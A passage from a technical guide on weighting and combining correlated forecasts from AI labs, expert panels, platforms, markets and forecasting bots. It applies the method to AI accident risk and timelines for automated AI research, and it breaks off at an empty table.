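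For dates and quantities, the default is to correct any clear bias in each source and then take an equal-weight average. Based on the table above, it seems best to keep equal weights unless one source's typical error is about twice the other's (four times the variance), preferably measured over at least 20 forecasts.

Extremizing should not be part of the default because it requires a defensible starting point and good reason to think the sources relied on different evidence. The user should still run the Bayesian rule with two or three plausible starting points, such as the rate of similar accidents or the panel's estimate from a year earlier. If the results stay close to the average, the choice of rule hardly matters. If one result is 18%, as in the example, the user should ask each side what evidence moved its estimate before relying on 4.5%.

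## Correcting for errors that the sources share

Averaging does not remove an error that every source shares. A user who treats such sources as independent will be too confident in the result, and may give too much weight to whichever side has more sources.

### How many independent sources a crowd is worth

The correlation r between two sources' errors measures how much error the sources have in common. If each source's error is a shared mistake plus an individual one, r is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared mistake.

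Suppose n sources all have error variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent sources would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, 300 experts are worth 300/90.7, or about 3.3 independent ones. In this simple case, the limit is 1/r, however many experts are added. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how general this problem is and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

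| Correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 300 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but if the correlation between their errors were 0.3, their average would be only about as accurate as that of 3.3 independent respondents. The large sample gives a precise measure of what AI researchers believe, but it does much less to make their average belief accurate.

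The answers alone don't show the shared mistake, because it shifts them all together. For the 300 experts, a standard error calculated from the spread of their answers would be about 0.05σ, but the typical error of their average is 0.55σ, eleven times as large.

The same limit applies when experts report probabilities, according to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012). This result helps set the fraction in the compromise version of the Bayesian rule, which adds only part of each source's log-odds shift from the starting point. For n equally good sources, the fraction is 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). The fraction of three quarters that turned the lab's 2% and the panel's 10% into 9.4% is therefore correct if the correlation r is one third.

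The typical value of r is uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. But *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an analysis in which 93% of the expert studies tested had correlations of 0.67 or higher. At 0.67, a panel of any size is worth at most 1.5 independent experts. Specialists may share more training and data than a mixed crowd, so it seems unwise to use the crowd figures for a panel of AI researchers.

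### Weights for two correlated sources

Suppose two sources have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and neither is consistently too high or too low. If the first gets weight w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

When r = 0, this is the inverse-variance formula for independent errors. The table shows the effect of raising r when the better source has a typical error of 1 and the weaker one 1.5.

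| Correlation | Best weight for the weaker source | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

At r = 0.8, the better source gets a weight of 1.24 and the weaker one gets −0.24. Combining them with these weights gives a variance of 0.95, only about 5% below the better source's variance of 1. Equal weights give a variance 41% higher than that of the better source alone.

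A negative weight on the weaker source puts the combined estimate outside the range of the two sources. If the better source says a model will be ready in 10 months and the weaker one says 14, the combined estimate is 9.1 months. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains why this can make sense. When errors are highly correlated, both sources are probably wrong in the same direction, and the weaker one is usually further off. The gap between them then indicates which way to correct the better estimate, and by roughly how much.

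The weaker source's weight turns negative when r exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 1/1.5, or 0.67. At exactly that ratio, the weaker source adds nothing, as when a panel takes the lab's date and adds random errors of its own.

Practitioners usually set negative weights to zero because the estimates behind them are too uncertain. With 20 shared past questions, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.55 to 0.92. Compared with using the better source alone, a weight of −0.24 reduces the variance by 5% if the true correlation is 0.8 but increases it by 21% if the true correlation is 0.5.

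Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that most methods require weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Under simple assumptions, this has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances before calculating the weights. Zero is still an arbitrary lower limit on the weights. Radchenko and colleagues tuned the limit on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Tuning it required a long series of resolved forecasts, which a lab and an AI panel don't have, so zero is a sensible limit for them.

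Equal weights are also safe in fewer cases when errors are correlated. With independent errors, an equal-weight average is more accurate than the better source alone until the weaker source's typical error is 1.73 times as large. The limit falls to 1.30 times at a correlation of r = 0.5 and to 1.11 times at r = 0.8. A user who is confident about which of two sources with strongly correlated errors is better should therefore rely mostly on that one.

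### Where AI forecasts share errors

Many AI forecasters extrapolate the same few benchmark trends. That may be why LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast for the length of software task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. Both groups had probably looked at METR's published measurements, so their agreement is weak evidence that the trend would continue. A flaw in METR's tasks would mislead both groups and any market trader who used the measurements.

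Announcements by labs can also lead several sources to rely on the same data. METR's November estimate and the AI Futures Project's revised dates both drew on Anthropic's internal data. If a forecasting platform's users then read both reports and raised their probabilities, an official who counted the lab, METR, the AI Futures Project and the platform as four sources would be counting much of the same data four times.

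Survey organisers can create a shared error by showing every respondent the same reference figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up survey of college graduates, a list of example odds may have caused much of the huge fall in the graduates' estimates of extinction risk. If it did, surveying more people with the same list would not have corrected the error. The same concern applies when a tournament gives participants a list of earlier forecasts.

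Forecasters also talk to one another, and many of those in the institute's 2022 tournament moved in the same circles. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) studies what happens when experts average their views with their contacts' before reporting. In one example, three experts start with forecasts of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. If the expert who started at 5 talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other, the reports become 3, 3 and 4, and their average rises to 3.33.

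The distortion can be much larger in a bigger group. Suppose ten equally good forecasters make independent errors, and one of them is well known. The well-known forecaster averages all ten views, while the other nine each average their own view with the well-known forecaster's original one. When the ten revised forecasts are averaged, that original view has 46% of the weight, and the result is only as accurate as the average of 4.1 independent forecasters. With a hundred people, the figure is still about four. Fernandes finds that talking does the least damage when everyone has the same number of contacts. Nearly everyone in AI forecasting reads the same few writers, so the field may be closer to the example with one well-known forecaster.

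### Language models and forecasting bots

Forecasters who consult language models may pick up the models' errors, and asking several models may not help. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with each question's background but no news search. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Some models' training data may have included the answers, but leaving out 154 questions suspected of this gave nearly the same correlation, 0.78. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

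The 0.77 correlation overstates how far the models made the same mistakes, because Spiro measured errors against what happened. If an event has a 30% chance, two perfect forecasters both say 30%, and both are 70 points off if it happens. Their errors match even though neither made a mistake. On the same questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, about half the models' scores. If nobody could have beaten the crowd, its score is all unavoidable error, and subtracting it leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes. The crowd could probably have done better, so the true figure is likely between 0.5 and 0.77. Even at 0.5, three models are worth only 1.5 independent ones. These are old models, and current ones may share more or fewer mistakes.

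Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd later moved toward the models' answers, but movement toward the truth explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

Before ChatGPT was released, human and model errors already followed a similar pattern across five subject areas. Both overestimated the probability of technology events by about 25 percentage points, although only 16 questions covered technology. The models may have learned human biases from the text they were trained on. If so, a language model is a poor check on a human forecast even if the forecaster never consulted one.

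AI forecasters can also copy other forecasts directly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and what appear to be market prices, and criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute for not dealing with copying on its benchmark. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this criticism, but a user who has both the market price and a forecast that tracks it this closely should count them as one estimate.

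Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments offer evidence about both correlation and quality. In summer 2026, the team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professional forecasters than the team of the ten best, and Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more also did worse. In the spring tournament of 173 bots, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Performance declined as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the added bots.

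Correlation alone couldn't have made the average less accurate. Adding equally good sources never does that, however correlated they are, because the effective number of sources never falls. The added bots must therefore have been worse. But their poor quality isn't a complete explanation either, because if their errors had been independent, they would largely have cancelled across hundreds of bots.

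Suppose ten good bots each have an error variance of 1, 264 weak ones each have 4, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the good bots then has a variance of 0.55, and the average of all 274 has 1.9. If the weak bots' errors were independent of each other and of the good bots' errors, the variance for all 274 would be only about 0.01. This is only a rough illustration, because the actual teams used medians for yes-or-no questions and neither report measured correlations. But the weak bots probably shared a good deal of error, because in spring Metaculus ran 65 models with the same prompt, which included an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo.

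A user choosing outside sources should therefore consider how strongly their errors correlate with the lab's, as well as how accurate they are. Suppose a lab's typical error is 1. One source has a typical error of 1.2, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the lab's. Another has a typical error of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. With the best weights, adding the first source reduces the error variance by 0.3%, while adding the second reduces it by 14%. Some bot makers already choose this way. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with the other models' forecasts.

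### Estimating correlation with few resolved questions

The most direct method is to compare the sources' past errors on the same questions. Quantities such as benchmark scores or release dates are better for this than yes-or-no events, because the size of each error gives more information. A correlation measured on only five questions is almost useless, since a measured value of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.3 to 0.99. Estimating correlations also adds error to fitted weights, which can make them less accurate than equal weights, according to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*.

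Correcting for shared errors can be worthwhile when there is more data. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) modelled 85 people's forecasts on 180 questions. They gave each person a skill level and each question a difficulty level, so that the model allowed for misleading questions that many people get wrong together. Related methods that treated the forecasts as independent were overconfident and scored worse.

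When few questions have resolved, a user can map the evidence behind each estimate to see where it overlaps. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that combining probabilities alone ignores the evidence behind them, and that different bodies of evidence can lead people to the same probability. Here is an invented evidence map for the chance of a serious AI accident.

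| Evidence | Lab | Expert panel | Open platform | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark trends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lab's published risk report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News of earlier AI accidents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased test results | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal incident records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accident rates in other industries | No | Yes | No | No |
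| Users' own statistical models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Prices of related contracts | No | No | No | Yes |

If every item is equally informative and has independent errors, the correlation between two sources is the number of items they share divided by the square root of the product of their item counts. Each source here uses four items. Any two outside sources share three, so their correlation is 0.75. The lab shares two with each outside source, so its correlation with each is 0.5.

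The formula also shows when a source deserves no weight. If a panel uses four items of evidence and the lab has those four plus five others, the correlation between their errors is 4/√36, or 0.67, and the ratio of the lab's error to the panel's is also 0.67. Because the two figures are equal, the panel's best weight is zero. The panel can still be useful if it interprets the evidence better than the lab does, which a count of items doesn't capture.

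Real pieces of evidence are never equally informative, so the count gives only a starting value for r. People can also estimate correlations directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found that direct judgments varied less than correlations derived by other methods, and that averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy. A government could ask two analysts to estimate r separately, one from past errors and one from the evidence map, and then average their answers.

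Collecting forecasts before any discussion also helps. The first forecasts show how much people disagreed before they influenced one another, and comparing them with the final ones shows whose view spread. Discussion can still make people more accurate by spreading good evidence, so the organiser should keep both sets. Anyone who relies on the final forecasts should not treat agreement among them as independent confirmation.

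### Asking people what others will say

Another approach is to ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what others will answer. The predictions can reveal how much of the group's opinion comes from information that everyone has.

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule of this kind in 2017. It chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people have to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 65% say yes because they know it is a large, famous city. Most of them expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many people to get it wrong. If people predict on average that 75% will say yes, "no" is more popular than predicted (35% against 25%), so the rule correctly chooses it.

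Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019) developed a related method for numerical estimates. Suppose public evidence about a risk points to 20%, and each panelist also has private evidence, which points to 40% on average. If panelists give the two equal weight, their average forecast is 30%. This average gives the public evidence too much weight because every panelist used it. With a large panel, the errors in the private evidence would mostly cancel, so the best estimate would be close to 40%.

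Panelists' predictions of one another's forecasts help to recover it. Each panelist expects the others to give half their weight to the public 20% and half to their private evidence, and her best guess about that evidence is her own forecast. The average forecast is 30%, so the average prediction of others' forecasts is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30%, or 25%. Palley and Soll's simplest correction adds the 5-point gap between these averages to the average forecast, raising it from 30% to 35%. If the user also knows that panelists give private evidence half the weight, she can divide the gap by 0.5 to get the full correction, to 40%.

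AI panels could try this with little extra work. The 2022 tournament already asked participants to predict other people's forecasts, though it used the answers for scoring. The correction's serious weakness is that it assumes people understand what others know. If panelists wrongly think that their colleagues dismiss AI risk, the gap between their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts reflects that misunderstanding, and the correction pushes the estimate too high. The correction also can't remove a mistake that affects both private and public evidence. For now, the corrected figure is most useful as a second estimate to compare with the plain average.

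### An audit for a lab estimate and three outside aggregates

1. List the evidence each source used, and mark everything that came from the lab.
2. Merge any source that mainly copies another, such as an AI forecaster that follows market prices.
3. Find out whether each group recorded its forecasts before or after its members saw other forecasts.
4. Estimate the correlation for each pair, with a low and a high value.
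5. Calculate the weights, setting any negative ones to zero, and see whether the answer changes much between the low and high correlations.
6. Widen the range to allow for the shared errors that remain.

Suppose the estimated chance of a serious accident is 2% from the lab, 10% from the panel, 8% from the platform and 12% from the market. Averaging the four log-odds equally gives 6.7%, with three quarters of the weight on the outside sources because there are three of them. Given the correlations from the evidence map, those three are worth only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.75), or 1.2, independent sources. If all four are equally accurate, the best weights are 40% for the lab and 20% for each outside source, which gives a combined estimate of 5.3%.

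Correcting the range matters more here. Suppose each source's log-odds are typically off by 1. If the four errors were independent, an equal-weight average would typically be off by 0.5, giving a range of 4.2% to 10.6%. With the correlations from the map, the typical error is 0.84 even with the best weights, and the range is 2.4% to 11.4%. An official who needs to know whether the risk is below 3% would wrongly rule out that possibility if they treated the sources as independent.

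Reweighting the four sources cannot remove errors in the benchmark trends or the lab's report, because all four used both items, which account for half of the combined estimate. The official should ask each source how its answer would change if the trends were misleading or the report had missed a failure. If the lab can share its test results and incident records with the panel, a new forecast based on all the evidence would be better. Under the map's assumptions, an estimate that weighted all eight items equally would have a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the best average of the four existing estimates.

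## Applying the method to AI capability timelines

Before combining a lab's forecast of when AI will gain some ability with an outside forecast, a user needs to know how far off each side's earlier forecasts were, and in which direction. The record of AI forecasts goes back only a few years and covers benchmarks, mathematics, revenue and the wider economy. Outsiders' forecasts were much more accurate in some of these areas than in others.

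### Outside forecasts so far

The oldest scored forecasts come from the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, in which 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
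| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the experts' advantage is probably closer to threefold. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts on AI.

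Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Experts did better on AI, but their larger errors on climate technology help explain why they had no overall lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, but this made only the AI experts more accurate. Part of the AI experts' lead may come from a habit of expecting their own field to move quickly.

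Two mechanical rules also did well, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. Individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. Anyone who offers a date for an AI milestone should therefore also give the date from a simple extrapolation and explain any difference.

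Todd's October 2026 comparison covers the following 18 months. It found that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, and that company leaders' predictions were slightly early. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and he published his own forecasts alongside the others. Annualised revenue in the table means the current rate of income extended over a full year.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
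|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

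The clearest miss is on FrontierMath, where Todd had expected 97% in 2030. Progress ran more than three years ahead of that forecast, even though Todd was already more optimistic than most forecasters. The programming result is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after LEAP's survey, which is lower than Todd's figure, but that score came from a single quarter's problems. According to a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's post, this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The median expert's 14% amounted to two of the 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 beat that forecast by only three problems, although the gap looks like four years of progress.

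AI's progress in mathematical research surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would at least help to solve one by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its performance on original research.

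Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On the curve that benchmark scores usually follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model at 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

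Some outside forecasters kept up with AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered an open online survey about the year ahead, run by the publication AI Digest. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is a human expert's score, they expected 1.1 and the best model reached 1.13. They overestimated the result on one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

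These respondents were self-selected, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Such people were bound to look accurate in a year of fast progress. But within the survey, those who expected it by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected it later. A person can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace people. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence about whose date for automated research to trust.

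Outside forecasters were most accurate about the economy. According to Todd, most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The panel was also fairly close on the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025, predicting 4% when the actual figure was 5.7%. Despite their optimism about benchmarks, the online survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

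Revenue is the exception. Even Epoch AI's optimistic respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Revenue can grow this fast when customers buy more of something they already use. GDP and employment change more slowly because they depend on how whole industries reorganise their work.

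### Lab leaders' dated predictions

Lab leaders made fewer forecasts with clear dates, and their measured record depends heavily on which ones an evaluator counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had resolved five of the eleven and judged one correct, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Amodei had said that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

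AI Forecast Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its verdicts also depend on how it turns a remark into a test. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The site tested whether demand for radiologists had fallen, and found that their number in the United States had grown by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than they do.

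How wrong Amodei's prediction was depends on its scope. Across the industry, it did not come true within the six months he gave. At Anthropic, Claude was writing a large majority of the code by 2026, so if the prediction is read as covering only Anthropic, it was about a year late.

OpenAI made a successful forecast that the site does not count. In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by the following September, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

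The definition sets no required success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later figures from OpenAI. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models. Someone who expects an intern to finish a day's work would call this a near miss. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so outsiders should give it some credit for the date, but less than for a hit that someone else had judged.

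These cases fit Todd's rule of thumb that what leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. OpenAI's intern arrived on time by the company's own account, and Amodei's forecast took up to three times as long as predicted on the generous reading. But the rule can be applied only to predictions that have come true, because the delay for the others can't be measured yet. Leaving those out makes the leaders look more punctual than they are. A fair record would list every dated prediction and give a minimum delay for those still unfulfilled.

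One outside group did about as well as the leaders without relying on a lab's private data. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development within two years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario has taken 13 to 17 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then.

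### How much correction the record supports

Nearly all these results come from one period, in which progress was fast and then accelerated. If the 2024 acceleration had faded, Todd's halfway forecasts would have been about right, superforecasters would have looked prudent, and lab leaders would have been years too early. Having many separate questions doesn't solve this problem, because most of them depend on the same underlying rate of progress and so amount to roughly one test of whether forecasters guessed that rate.

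The choice of questions also favours some groups. Organisers like benchmark questions because they resolve quickly, but these are the questions on which outsiders have underestimated progress most. The same people would have done much better on questions about AI's effects on hospitals, courts and payrolls. Automated AI research falls somewhere between these two kinds of question. It requires long projects with unclear goals, which benchmarks measure badly, but a lab can adopt it without waiting for regulators or customers.

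Forecasters also learn. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP twice asked the same people how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If a forecast already includes a correction for past slowness, adding another full correction would count that slowness twice.

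These considerations support correcting both lab and outside estimates, by amounts that the user states openly and varies. A lab's time to a milestone might be multiplied by 1 to 3, following Todd's rule. For an outside estimate, it seems reasonable to cut the time by between zero and one half. The largest benchmark misses would justify a larger cut, but the record on the economy would justify none.

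### Current forecasts for automated AI research

Forecasters rarely define automated research the same way, so their dates need a common target before anyone compares them. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher is a good choice because it describes a staffing decision that a lab could face. Forecasts for this target are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

| Source and date | What it forecast | Date given | Date for the target |
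|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) | Probably later than the goal |
| AI Digest's open survey, for 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | 2030 | 2030 or earlier |
| Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | Over 99% automation of AI research | Late 2032 | About the same |
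| LEAP superforecasters, May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks; AGI | 2028; 2047 | Between the two |
| LEAP experts, May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks; AGI | 2030; 2050 | Between the two |

The panel did not forecast when AI could replace human researchers, but two of its other forecasts set limits on the date. An AI that can replace them can surely complete a software task that takes a person eight hours, so it should come no earlier than that milestone. It should also come no later than AGI, which by the panel's definition must outperform AI researchers along with other professionals. For the experts, these limits are twenty years apart. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2036, but their answers give no reason to prefer it to 2032 or 2042.

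The upper limit is also weak because LEAP asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, and they may not agree until some time after it does. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of progress and adding separate questions that organisers can score. A direct question about AI researchers would help a lab or a government more than any conversion of the existing answers.

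Kwa (2026) describes the assumptions in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* as deliberately conservative. He used the rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress from early 2026. METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, which suggests an earlier date. If the whole industry had doubled its pace and sustained it, the six years left in his forecast would shrink to about three, putting 99% automation in late 2029. This estimate is crude because his model may already allow for some acceleration and METR looked at only one company.

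The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a date can depend on a few inputs. In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simple model of when an automated coder would arrive, an easier milestone than the target. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now U, reaches V when coding is automated, and its excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait in months is

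D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The excess over 1, which represents no uplift, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The wait would be 33 months if the present uplift were 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in its second developer trial, and 13 months if it were the fourfold uplift reported in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

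The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic. Its staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because one of the models, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five after considering other researchers' views. Two of this outside forecast's three inputs therefore rest on the lab's own figures, so a user should not treat the forecast as independent of the lab.

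The group's fuller forecasts in August put the automated coder at November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Within three months, all of them expected the harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. In August, Lifland's median date for the coder was 41 months away, and the end of 2027 was 16 months away. His expected wait therefore shortened by a factor of at least 2.5 after a single major piece of evidence. Any outside forecast for this milestone could shift by as much again.

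New evidence would not bring all forecasters into agreement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports the pilot study in which superforecasters moved close to AI forecasting experts once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. The study measured progress in effective compute, meaning how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a new model. Both groups thought they would learn little from a high score on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected one by 2027. When they assumed instead that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the AI forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

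That last disagreement is about what automated research would lead to, so a user should keep it out of the estimate of when automated research will arrive. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that experts at a workshop did not agree on whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off, and they warn that new data may not settle the question. A lab and a government can agree on when the AI researcher will arrive and still disagree widely about what will happen in the following year.

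### Combining a lab's date with an outside date

Suppose a lab's staff have a median forecast of 12 months from now (the end of 2027) for the first superhuman AI researcher, and an outside group has a median of 36 months (the end of 2029). These numbers are invented, but both fall within the range of current forecasts.

Combining such waits on a logarithmic scale works better, because errors in them tend to be proportional to their length. A project expected to take a year can easily run two years late, but it can't finish two years early. Todd's rule likewise lengthens a forecast by a multiple. On this scale, an error of 0.7 means that a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of e^0.7, or about 2. Suppose the lab's error is 0.7 and the outside group's is 0.9, a factor of about 2.5. Lifland's revision suggests that 0.9 is not too high. Suppose also that the correlation between the errors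 is 0.5, because both sides extrapolate the same benchmarks and the outsiders use some of the lab's data.

The formula for two correlated sources then gives the lab a weight of 0.74 and the outside group 0.26:

0.74 × ln 12 + 0.26 × ln 36 = 2.77

The combined estimate is e^2.77, or 16 months, which falls in spring 2028. The combined error is 0.67 on the log scale, so the 80% range runs from about 7 to 38 months.

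The exact weights matter little here. Equal weights, the default when neither side has a long record, would give 21 months with almost the same error (0.69). Changing the correlation has a similarly small effect. The estimate would be 18 months if the errors were independent and 14 months if their correlation were 0.7.

Correcting for past bias matters more. Doubling the lab's figure to 24 months, the middle of Todd's range, moves the combined median to 27 months, or early 2029. But correcting only the lab's tendency to forecast too early ignores the other half of the record, which shows that outsiders forecast too late. The table gives the combined median in months, with the weights held at 0.74 and 0.26.

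| Lab's figure | Outside figure as given (36) | Cut by a third (24) | Cut by half (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
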